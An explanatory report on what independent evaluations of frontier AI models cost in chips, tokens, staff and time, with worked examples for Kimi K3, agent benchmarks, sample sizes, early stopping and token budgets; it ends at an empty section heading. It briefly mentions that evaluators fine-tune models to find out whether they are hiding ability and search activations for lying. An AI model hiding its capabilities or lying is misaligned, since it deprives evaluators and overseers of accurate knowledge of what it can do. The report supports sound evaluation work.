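# Compute and engineering resources required to examine a frontier AI model independently

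## What does an outside examination of a frontier model consume?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The company that builds it also tests it and publishes some of its findings. In an outside examination, people from other organizations check those findings or look for things the company missed. This takes money, computers and people's time, and the amounts depend heavily on what the examiners want to know.

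Governments examine frontier models through testing institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's CAISSI, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that the two jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Transluce do similar work, as do university researchers, usually with less money. Paid auditors are the least developed group. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for an industry of them with deep and secure access to what companies keep private. According to the paper, most outside assessments now rely on public information and publicly available products. Examiners with more access usually get it through a one-off contract whose terms are rarely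 public.

An examination's independence depends partly on who funds it and who can block it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or the supplier of the machines. The evaluators must also have the resources to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. Kenya's AI Safety Institute illustrates the difference between designing tests and running them. In a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, its researchers built new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the UK led the testing, and no published record shows Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, but computing credits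 as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. Brundage and colleagues worry more about auditors paid by the company they audit, and want them to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing and industry.

### The work and what it uses

Outside examiners do four kinds of work on the model itself:

- They run it through large sets of tests. In such an inference sweep the examiners give the model many tasks, repeat each one and vary the settings, and they leave the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as they are.
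- They train it further, to find out the worst it could do if someone altered it or if it were hiding ability. This is adversarial fine-tuning.
- They study its internal workings. That means recording activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes text, and searching them for things the output may not show, such as lying.
- They try to reproduce what the developer claims, for instance a test score or a result about safety.

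The most familiar expense is tokens, the units of text a model reads or writes. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, and developers sell tokens by the million. Examiners who run the model themselves pay instead for GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is the use of one AI chip for one hour. These examiners also need storage, since a large model alone takes up more than a terabyte. Examinations also take staff time, both from engineers who get the model running and from specialists who design tests and read transcripts.

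An outside examination also takes calendar time. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. An examination that takes three months may therefore describe a product that is no longer available. The examiner also needs access, meaning what the developer lets an outsider see and do, and often can't buy it at any price.

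### Closed and open weights

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and runs the hardware. The examiner sends text over the internet, gets text back and pays per token. The examiner needs no chips and very little engineering, and can work out the bill from a price list. But the developer decides which version of the model is used. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study that used one closed and one open model to simulate survey respondents, says this affects reproducibility, because a researcher can keep an open model unchanged and rerun it indefinitely, while a hosted version can change over time.

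The developer also decides which safeguards are on. Published comparisons of Kimi K3 with the leading American models on hacking tasks used closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most those models could do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cautions that companies do not ordinarily serve the models this way. An outsider with only ordinary paid access would have tested them with the safeguards on.

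Anyone can download an open-weight model, but they then need somewhere to run it. They can instead buy tokens from a company that already hosts it. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists the model at $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 for input its servers have recently processed, and $15 per million output tokens. Buying tokens is often enough for a plain inference sweep, but not for studying activations, because the seller normally returns only text.

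### Two formulas

A first estimate of the hardware needs only two pieces of arithmetic. The first gives the memory that the weights take up:

*memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter*

A parameter is a single weight, which takes 2 bytes when stored as a 16-bit number, 1 byte in 8 bits and half a byte in 4 bits. All the weights must normally sit in the chips' own fast memory while the model runs, so the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter determines the minimum number of chips an examiner needs, however little text there is to process. Training needs several times more memory.

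The second formula gives the computing work, in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

*work ≈ 2 FLOP × active parameters, for each token processed*

*work ≈ 6 FLOP × active parameters, for each token trained on*

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token because the chip multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. Training begins with the same pass through the network, then works backward to compute how the error depends on the activations and on the weights. Each of those two calculations takes about another 2 FLOP per parameter. These rules of thumb leave out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, so they underestimate the compute needed for very long transcripts.

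"Active" matters because most of the largest open models are now mixtures of experts. In such a model most of the weights belong to separate blocks called experts, and for each token a small component, the router, picks a few of them and skips the rest. *Kairos* (2026), a paper about a much smaller model of this type, has the usual way of counting:

*active = total − expert parameters + expert parameters × (experts chosen ÷ experts available)*

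Kimi K3 is a good worked example because it is very large and its weights are public. Moonshot AI concedes that it trails the best closed models of its time, but it was still a frontier model at its release by the definition Brundage and colleagues use, which includes systems up to a year behind the state of the art. The company's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active, with 16 of 896 experts (one in 56) chosen for each token. Solving the formula with those numbers gives about 2,745 billion parameters in the experts. Each token uses about 49 billion of them, plus all of the roughly 55 billion parameters outside the experts.

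Kimi K3 needs about 2 × 104 billion = 208 billion FLOP for each token it reads or writes, and about 624 billion for each token of training. A model of the same size that used all its weights would need 27 times as much. All 2.8 trillion parameters still have to be loaded into memory, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. This design is very economical for a company with millions of customers, but not for an outsider who wants to run a few hundred tests and has to pay to hold the whole model while hardly using it.

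### How many chips Kimi K3 needs

Moonshot distributes the weights in a 4-bit format. At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion parameters should take 1.4 terabytes, but Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured the download at 1,560.94 gigabytes. Most of the difference arises because the format adds a one-byte scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the size to 4.25 bits per weight, and because the download keeps some of the weights in 16 bits. If the experts take 4.25 bits per weight and everything else takes 16, the total is 1.46 + 0.11 = 1.57 terabytes, within one percent of the measured size.

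Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 1,560.94 gigabytes of weights alone fill 19.5 chips, or 20 in practice. That leaves only about 39 gigabytes to spare across all 20, and the model also needs working memory, mostly for its record of each conversation in progress. vLLM is a widely used free program for running models, and its deployment recipe, *Kimi-K3* (2026), puts the minimum at 1,680 gigabytes, or 21 chips. That estimate was made before the weights came out. Since H100s normally come eight to a machine, the practical number is higher. Hyperstack used 32 in four machines, which left about 1,000 gigabytes free.

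Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. According to vLLM's release-day guide, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model barely fits on one machine with eight B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200 chips. vLLM's recipe also includes a set-up with 16 H200 chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving many users efficiently, but an examiner can ignore that recommendation.

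Getting correct answers out of the chips is harder than renting them. A set-up that spans two machines needs a fast direct link between them, as Lambda, another cloud company, specifies for its own 16-chip version. According to the vLLM recipe, Kimi K3 occasionally writes tool requests in a format that its own software doesn't expect. Moonshot warns that output quality can become highly unstable if the surrounding program doesn't pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it. An examiner who misses either problem will record a fault in the set-up as a weakness of the model.

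### What the chips cost to rent

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives index prices for the four relevant Nvidia chips on November 28, 2026. Multiplied out for the smallest documented Kimi K3 cluster of each type, with 720 hours to a 30-day month, they come to:

| Cluster | Price per GPU-hour | Cluster per hour | Cluster for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
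| 8 × B300 | $10.85 | $86.80 | $62,496 |
| 32 × H100 | $2.95 | $94.40 | $67,968 |
| 16 × H200 | $6.88 | $110.08 | $79,258 |
| 16 × B200 | $9.52 | $152.32 | $109,670 |

The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would cost about $500,000 a month at the B300 price.

These prices are "implied", and what an examiner actually pays depends heavily on the seller. Hyperstack advertised its 32 H100s at $64 an hour, or $2 per chip. In October, IntuitionLabs found list prices of $3.99 per H100 at Lambda and Runpod and $6.88 for on-demand use at Amazon's cloud service, which would make the same cluster $128 or $220 an hour. The price also depends on what is measured, even for the same chip in the same week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that transaction price for mid-October alongside a median advertised price of $3.53. An estimate for renting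 Kimi K3's hardware can easily be off by a factor of two in either direction, so quoting one to the dollar makes little sense without naming the provider.

Prices also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a fixed budget bought 28% fewer hours after five months. Providers had also run out of chips to rent on demand, which may be worse than a high price for an examiner with a deadline. Phillips' *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026) found that token prices moved in the opposite direction from GPU rents during 2026, so a comparison between buying tokens and renting chips goes out of date faster than either price alone.

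That comparison depends mostly on how busy the examiner can keep the chips. By the FLOP formula, one H100 running at its peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second should produce about 4,800 Kimi K3 tokens per second. vLLM measured 118 tokens per second when serving a single user on 16 of the newer GB300 chips. The chips have to fetch the active weights from memory for each token, and with only one conversation running they spend nearly all their time fetching. At the B300 price, those 16 chips cost $173.60 an hour and produce about 425,000 tokens, or $409 per million tokens, compared with the $15 Moonshot charges. Adding a small draft model that predicts several tokens ahead for the large model to check raises the speed to 370 tokens per second and cuts the cost to $130 per million.

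The rest of the gap closes only when many runs share the machine. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) put the cost of running open-weight models at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens when rented chips are fully used. Matching Moonshot's price for Kimi K3 would take at least 27 simultaneous conversations if each ran at the single-user speed, and more in practice, because each one slows down as others join. An examiner with several hundred separate test tasks can easily run that many at once, but one following a single long conversation step by step cannot.

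## What does it cost to run a frontier model through a set of tests?

A price list gives the cost of a token. The bill for an inference sweep follows from four more numbers:

*cost = models × tasks × repeats × tokens per run × price per token*

A run is one attempt by a model at one task. Testing three models on 200 tasks, with five repeats of each, takes 3,000 runs. If each run uses 20,000 tokens at an average price of $10 per million, the 3,000 runs cost $600. If the tasks need an agent that uses 2 million tokens per run, they cost $60,000 at the same price.

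In a question-and-answer test, the model answers each question once, which usually costs cents per question. The total depends on the number of questions and how long the model reasons before answering. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ran two OpenAI models on the same seven benchmarks in 2025. GPT-4o, which answers directly, generated about 5.5 million tokens, while the reasoning model o1 generated more than 44 million and cost $2,767 to test.

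An agent works in steps, such as opening a file or running a command, and at every step the model reads the whole transcript again. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the transcript is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has read about 5 million (1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million). Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. So tokens per run dominate the cost of agent tests, and nearly all of them are input. Sellers offset this by charging much less for cached input, which is text their servers have recently processed. ModelIndex's *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Anthropic's strongest public model at $8 per million input tokens but $0.20 per million cached ones.

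Some tests have the agent train models itself, which adds another term to the formula, GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour. Lower token prices don't reduce this term. The EvalEval Coalition, a research collaboration on AI testing, worked through several such cases in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an article published on Hugging Face in April 2026. OpenAI's MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours on one A10 chip for each of 75 data-science competitions. That makes 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour, and tokens for the model OpenAI tested roughly double the total to $5,500. The Well, a benchmark for neural networks that simulate physics, involves no language model. To test one new design, researchers train it on 16 datasets at five learning rates for 12 hours each, which takes 960 H100-hours. The coalition priced those at $2.50 an hour, or $2,400 in total; at the late-November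 price of $2.95, they would cost $2,832.

### The published bills

The same article has the most detailed public accounting of agent tests. Its main example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for which Kapoor and colleagues compared nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They made 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. Testing one model on one benchmark cost $494 on average. Another researcher, Ndzomga, reproduced the tests for $46,000, so the total is probably a fair guide to what an outsider would have paid.

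Costs vary widely around the average. One pass through GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and how the testers set it up. The table gives the coalition's cost estimates for one evaluation of each kind and for eight repeats.

| Test | One evaluation | Cost | With eight repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models × 9 benchmarks | $40,000 | $320,000 |
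| PaperBench | one agent, 20 papers | $9,500 | $76,000 |
| MLE-bench | one agent, 75 competitions | $5,500 | $44,000 |
| GAIA, dearest set-up | one agent, all tasks | $2,829 | $22,632 |
| The Well | one design, 80 trainings | $2,400 | $19,200 |

PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With OpenAI's o1 as the agent, tokens cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 in all. A cheaper model graded the results for $66 per paper, which adds $1,320. The agent also used an A10 chip for 12 hours per paper, which adds $360 at $1.50 an hour. The total is $9,680, close to the coalition's rounded $9,500. Grading with o1 would have cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600, about twice the cost of the agent's work. The basic formula leaves out grading, so an examiner who relies on model judges has to add it, and human graders cost even more.

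Much of the variation in the cost of agent tests comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent. The Exgentic project spent $22,000 running different agent set-ups on identical tasks and found a 33-fold difference in cost. Higher spending often doesn't improve results. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while a different scaffold with GPT-5 got 42% for $171. The two agents differ in both model and scaffold, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible. Still, an examiner can pay nine times more than necessary without noticing, unless someone has published a cheaper set-up to compare with.

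The reason to pay for eight repeats is that a single run of each task can't show which tasks an agent completes reliably. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, agents that succeeded in 60% of single runs succeeded eight times out of eight on only 25% of tasks. If they had had a 60% chance of success on every task, that figure would have been under 2% (0.6⁸), so they must have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. Repeats also expose faulty tests. According to the Hugging Face article, faults in the test environment affected about 40% of runs on two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, and an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. The leaderboard's team has stopped adding models while it works on reliability.

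### What testing a late-2026 model costs

Those bills are for models like o1 and GPT-5, which are well behind today's best. Artificial Analysis tests new models on its Intelligence Index, a combined score from nine benchmarks, and publishes enough detail to work out the cost. The questions and repeats listed in its methodology come to 6,252 runs per model. Of these, 4,000 are single questions with open answers. Most of the rest are agent tasks, such as fixing real software or carrying out a scientific workflow, and one benchmark allows up to 500 turns per task.

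Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* records 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens for one pass, or about 4.5 million tokens read and 44,000 written per run. At $40 per million, the output costs $11,000. The cost of the input depends almost entirely on how much of it is cached. The total would be $237,400 with no caching and $16,660 with all the input cached. Neither extreme is realistic, because agents reread old text at each step but also take in new text. If 95% of the input comes from the cache, the total is about $27,700, and at 90% it's about $38,700. A realistic bill for one pass is therefore around $30,000 to $40,000, excluding charges for cache storage, judge models and the isolated computers on which the agents work. An examiner whose software accidentally breaks caching could pay six times as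 much for the same results.

Artificial Analysis' headline cost for the same model is $26.54 per task. This is a weighted average in which a costly agent task counts for far more than a factual question, so multiplying it by 6,252 would not give the total cost. If the weights are the same as in the firm's index, agent tests carry 70% of the weight. If plain questions also cost almost nothing, an average agent task costs about $38 ($26.54 ÷ 0.70), roughly twenty times the cost of a run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

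Other leading models are much cheaper. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of the index in October, it found that the ten best-scoring models cost between $0.96 and $13.04 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04. The effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons, matters as much as the choice of model. At low effort, Opus 5.5 cost only $0.98 per task but scored 35, so an examiner who saves money that way tests a considerably weaker system than a determined user could get. The top setting isn't always worth paying for, though. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model 49 points at maximum effort and 50 at the setting just below.

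### How many runs a finding needs

A budget for testing should start from the size of the effect the examiner wants to detect. For comparing two success rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, the standard formula is:

*runs per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which means that if the models were really equal, the examiner would wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means the examiner would detect a true difference of the stated size 80% of the time. Telling 50% from 55% takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.05², or about 1,560 runs per model. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, a 10-point difference takes only about 385 runs per model, while a one-point difference takes about 39,000.

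Published agent tests are usually far smaller than this. Artificial Analysis runs the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, three times each. By the same formula, 198 runs can reliably separate two models only if they are at least about 14 points apart. In September, Artificial Analysis reported 59.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 52.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would appear about 15% of the time. Astra's 19-point lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is much less likely to be due to chance.

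The formula assumes that every run is independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. Running 100 tasks 16 times each gives 1,600 runs, but if the model always passes or always fails any given task, the repeats add nothing, and the examiner has only 100 observations of how it handles tasks of that type. Giving both models the same tasks recovers some of the lost precision, because each task's difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Adding tasks is still better than adding repeats for measuring general ability, and the runs cost the same, but someone has to write the new tasks.

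Showing that something is rare takes a different calculation. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* runs is 0.999ⁿ. An examiner who stopped after 1,000 runs would therefore have a 37% chance of missing it. The chance falls below 5% only after 2,994 runs, so the rule of thumb is that claiming a rate under 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without an incident. A single incident raises the requirement to about 4,740 runs. Claiming a rate under 1 in 10,000 takes about ten times as many runs in each case. Even then, the claim covers only situations like the ones tested.

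The next table shows what both requirements cost for one model. The first row assumes a 1,000-token question and a 5,000-token answer at Fable 5.2's November prices. The leaderboard row uses the $1.84 average, and the other rows use Artificial Analysis' cost per task from October and November 2026.

| Basis | Cost per run | 1,560 runs | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, Fable 5.2 | $0.21 | $320 | $620 |
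| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum effort | $1.27 | $2,000 | $3,800 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard average | $1.84 | $2,900 | $5,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | $6.24 | $9,700 | $18,700 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | $10.04 | $15,700 | $30,100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | $26.54 | $41,400 | $79,600 |

Comparing two models requires the amount in the middle column for each model. The index mixes cheap questions with agent tasks, so a test of only agent tasks would cost more than the lower rows show. At $38 per run, 3,000 runs of Fable 5.2 would cost $114,000. Tests as heavy as PaperBench would be prohibitively expensive at this precision, because 3,000 runs at $475 per paper would cost more than $1.4 million.

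Time is less of an obstacle. Fable 5.2 takes 44 minutes per index task on average, so running 1,560 tasks one at a time would take 48 days. An examiner whose account allows 100 runs at a time would finish in half a day.

### Cutting the number of tasks

Static tests, in which the model answers fixed questions, use much more computing than they need. Perlitz and colleagues, whose work the Hugging Face article summarizes, found that they could cut the computing for HELM, a large collection of such tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and get nearly the same ranking of models. Most questions are so easy or so hard that all the models do equally well on them. A project called tinyBenchmarks reduced MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. It used item response theory, a method from school exam design that estimates from past results how hard each question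 is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones.

The method needs past results, which a newly written test for a dangerous ability doesn't have. Shortening a test also preserves mainly how models rank against each other. An examiner trying to show that a behavior occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs can't use a hundredfold reduction, since it would remove 99% of the opportunities to see the behavior.

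Agent tests shrink much less, by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The best available method keeps only the tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. Artificial Analysis did something similar with CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, when it removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. Keeping only tasks of middling difficulty is sensible for ranking models but a poor choice for a safety examination, because dropping the tasks no model has ever passed means missing the first success on one. Dropping only the easy tasks avoids this but saves less.

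Nobody has found a general way to compress tests that involve training. PaperBench has a version called Code-Dev that assesses the agent's code without running it, which cuts the cost of an evaluation from about $9,500 to $4,200. But Code-Dev doesn't check whether the code reproduces the paper's results. That may be acceptable for a quick screening, but less so for a finding that someone will dispute.

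### Stopping early

The other way to save is to keep all the tasks but stop repeating them once the answer is clear. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that does this within its testing software, Inspect. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains the statistics behind it. As the runs come in, the tool estimates the success rate for each task and each group of tasks, along with a credible interval, the range in which the true rate probably lies. Either of two rules can end the sampling.

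The precision rule stops the test when the interval is narrow enough. In Pilditch's tests the target was a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide, which puts the estimate within about 2.5 points either way. The stabilization rule stops the test when the interval has practically stopped shrinking, so further runs would cost money and add little. If neither condition is met, the test runs to its planned end.

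Early stopping is most dangerous when success is rare, because one success in several hundred attempts may be what the examiner is looking for. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so the actual interval must be less than one percentage point wide. It also makes the stabilization rule five times stricter. In a simplified calculation, a model that never succeeds would have to fail about 350 times before the precision rule ended the test, compared with about 70 without this adjustment. This is useful protection, but it is still far short of the 3,000 runs needed to rule out a success rate of 1 in 1,000. To make that claim, an examiner would need to set a stricter target or leave the tool off.

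Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, combining three types of score (pass or fail, a grade from 0 to 10, and a continuous scale) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks, each repeated ten times, for about 2,000 planned runs. He completed all the runs and had the software record where it would have stopped, so he could compare the shortened result with the full one. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, with an average of 81%. Stopping early would have changed the scores by 0.6 points out of 100 on average and by 2.2 at most. If the full plan cost $10,000 and every run cost the same, the average bill would fall to about $1,900.

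These are good results for the kind of test he used, but there are reasons to expect smaller savings on long agent tasks. His benchmarks were all public and static, covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and writing. They also used ten repeats, which left many to cut, whereas agent tests often have one to three. Even after all 198 runs of Terminal-Bench, an ordinary 97% interval around a score of 50% would be about 15 points wide, three times the target, so the precision rule would never apply. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that designs with fewer repeats may save fewer runs, but adds that cutting even a few can be worthwhile when each is long and expensive.

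The saving also depends on the type of score. It was 95% on average for continuous scores, which carry more information per run, and 73% for pass-or-fail scores, the usual kind in agent tests. The guard for rare successes played no part in the main experiment, since even the weakest setting had a success rate of about 5%, but Pilditch checked it separately. In tests of dangerous abilities, success rates may well be close to zero, so the guard would be active much of the time and the saving would be smaller.

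With continuous scores, the tool would have stopped after 54 to 142 runs in a set of 200 tasks, so some tasks would never have been run. Skipping them hardly matters for an average, but it matters a great deal if the model does something alarming on one of them. Stopping early also saves little money when an examiner in a hurry launches hundreds of agent runs at the same time, because most of the money is gone by the time the tool has enough data to stop.

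An examiner can check cheaply whether they would get the same saving, because the tool also works on finished evaluations. Anyone with a complete set of agent runs can use it to see how many were unnecessary before trusting it to stop a live test.

### Sharing the logs

Several groups often pay for the same evaluation. A developer runs a benchmark, a university repeats part of it, an auditor runs it again on another version of the model, and each publishes little more than a percentage. The EvalEval Coalition wants testers to publish the complete record of every run, and its Every Eval Ever project provides a common format, with converters for widely used testing programs such as Inspect. The next group could then take its baseline from the published records and spend its money on new variations.

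The Hugging Face article claims that using each expensive evaluation twice would save more than all the compression methods combined. Its own numbers only partly support this. Reuse by two groups halves the cost for each, but filtering agent tasks already saves at least as much. The claim does hold for tests that involve training, which nobody can compress.

Logs are probably more useful to an outside examiner as evidence than as a way to save money. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team found in its own logs that one scaffold had leaked test data to the agents, and removed that scaffold in December 2025. No one could have found the leak from a table of scores. But an examiner who reuses a developer's logs saves money at the expense of some independence, because the developer chose the prompts, scaffold and model version. A sensible compromise is to rerun a small random sample of the tests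 and use the rest of the logs only if the new results match the logged ones.

Publishing complete logs can also spoil a test, because the logs contain the questions and later models may train on them. Testers are therefore keeping more of their questions and answers private. Artificial Analysis reports that 60% of its index now comes from benchmarks with private questions or answers. Logs from those benchmarks can be shared only with people who agree to keep them confidential.

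### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

The price of any fixed level of ability is falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, based on token counts from the research group Epoch AI and old price lists from Artificial Analysis for April 2024 to November 2025. Its estimate for software tasks is shaky because it depends on 13 data points and the margin of error includes no decline. Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* puts the yearly decline at a factor of 9 to 900. Gundlach and colleagues think that estimates of this kind run high because they track the price per token and don't account for how many more tokens newer models use.

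Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. The two trends are compatible. In the paper's example, if tokens become ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much computing, the best result costs ten times as much. If costs kept rising at this rate, an examiner who spent $10,000 testing this year's best model would need $30,000 to $180,000 for next year's.

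Costs in 2026 fit that pattern. In June The Decoder reported that a full index run of Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940, twice as much as for the model before it. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost about 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75%. The $30,000 to $40,000 for Fable 5.2, on a harder set of tests, is more than ten times what the firm paid to test o1 in 2025. A model with a low token price can still be expensive to run. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) calculated that this mid-range model would cost more per task at its regular price than the larger Opus 4.8, because it wrote more and took many more turns.

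Harder tests also add to the increase. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task on the September version of the index and $6.24 on the October version, for which Artificial Analysis had replaced several benchmarks with harder ones. The model's token prices did not change. Some of the difference may come from how the firm averages costs, since in June it was still dividing the total by the number of tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But testers have little choice about moving to harder tests, because a benchmark can't distinguish between the leading models once they all pass it.

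Cottier suggests that thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities may cost millions of dollars a year. At $114,000 per claim, testing nine claims about rare behaviors in one expensive model would cost more than $1 million. He argues that the expense is worthwhile because testing today's best model gives early warning of abilities that will soon be cheap enough for almost anyone to use.

A cheaper model can match a frontier model's score within three months. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3. Twenty-six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, within one point of Astra at less than a quarter of the cost per task. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that by mid-November GPT-6.2 Sol had matched Astra at about 15% of the cost. An examiner who only wants to know what AI at that level can do could have waited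 about eleven weeks and saved about 85%. Waiting doesn't work for someone who has to decide whether Astra itself is safe to release, since a cheaper model with the same score may behave differently.

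## How large a token budget is needed before a failure means inability?

AISI's private set of hacking exercises includes six that would take a human expert eight hours or more. In spring 2026 AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the model solved five of the six every time. It solved the sixth less reliably, but once AISI removed the token limit, it solved that one on every attempt too, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* An examiner with only the capped results would have mistaken a shortage of tokens for a weakness in the model.

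A token budget is the most tokens an agent may use in one run before the testing software stops it. Every agent test needs one, or a similar limit on turns, hours or dollars, because a stuck agent can run indefinitely. Published results often omit the token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked 61 sources for scores on the benchmarks they studied, and 42 of them didn't give one.

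### Why a capped score is a lower bound

McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, plot a model's results as a success curve:

*S(t) = runs that solved their task within t tokens ÷ all runs*

The score at any token budget is a lower bound on the score at every larger one, because a run that solved its task after 3 million tokens still counts as a success at 30 million. If the score leveled off long before the limit, a larger budget would probably raise it only slightly. If it was still rising when the runs stopped, nobody knows how much higher it would have gone, and the remaining failures are weak evidence that the model can't do those tasks.

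One set of runs at the largest budget gives the whole curve of performance against token budget, so an examiner doesn't have to pay for separate runs at smaller budgets. METR cautions that this works only if agents would behave the same way with a smaller budget. They may not, since METR's software reminds agents to submit their work when they have nearly run out of tokens. METR attributes a jump at the end of some of its curves to that reminder.

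The formula also counts any correct answer the model gave along the way, even one it later replaced with a wrong answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, a test of medical advice. Counting any correct answer makes sense for hacking, where an attacker can test whether a stolen password works, but it makes less sense for advice that a patient can't check.

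### One long run or many short ones

An examiner can spend extra tokens serially, by letting one run continue for longer, or in parallel, by starting several separate runs. Serial spending gives the agent time to explore and to fix its mistakes. Parallel spending gives it more chances to start well. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

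*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but the extra attempts only help someone who can tell which one worked.

McFadyen and colleagues compared giving a fixed number of tokens to one run with dividing the same number among ten runs. The figures are averages over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

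| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Any of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |

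Dividing the tokens helps a lot on the last two, where the model just answers a question. On the other three, the agent has to build something step by step, and ten short runs do better than one long run only when the total budget is close to the maximum tested. The newer models also gained less from fresh starts, and three of them did slightly worse on FrontierMath with the divided budget.

Very long runs may lose their advantage over repeated attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess. Repeated attempts gain 400 points on that scale for every tenfold increase in tokens. Several systems gained faster than that at small budgets, but their gains slowed at larger ones until a longer run was no better than repeated attempts. The sensible design is therefore to make each run long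 enough for a serious attempt and use the remaining tokens for repeats.

### The evidence from hacking tasks

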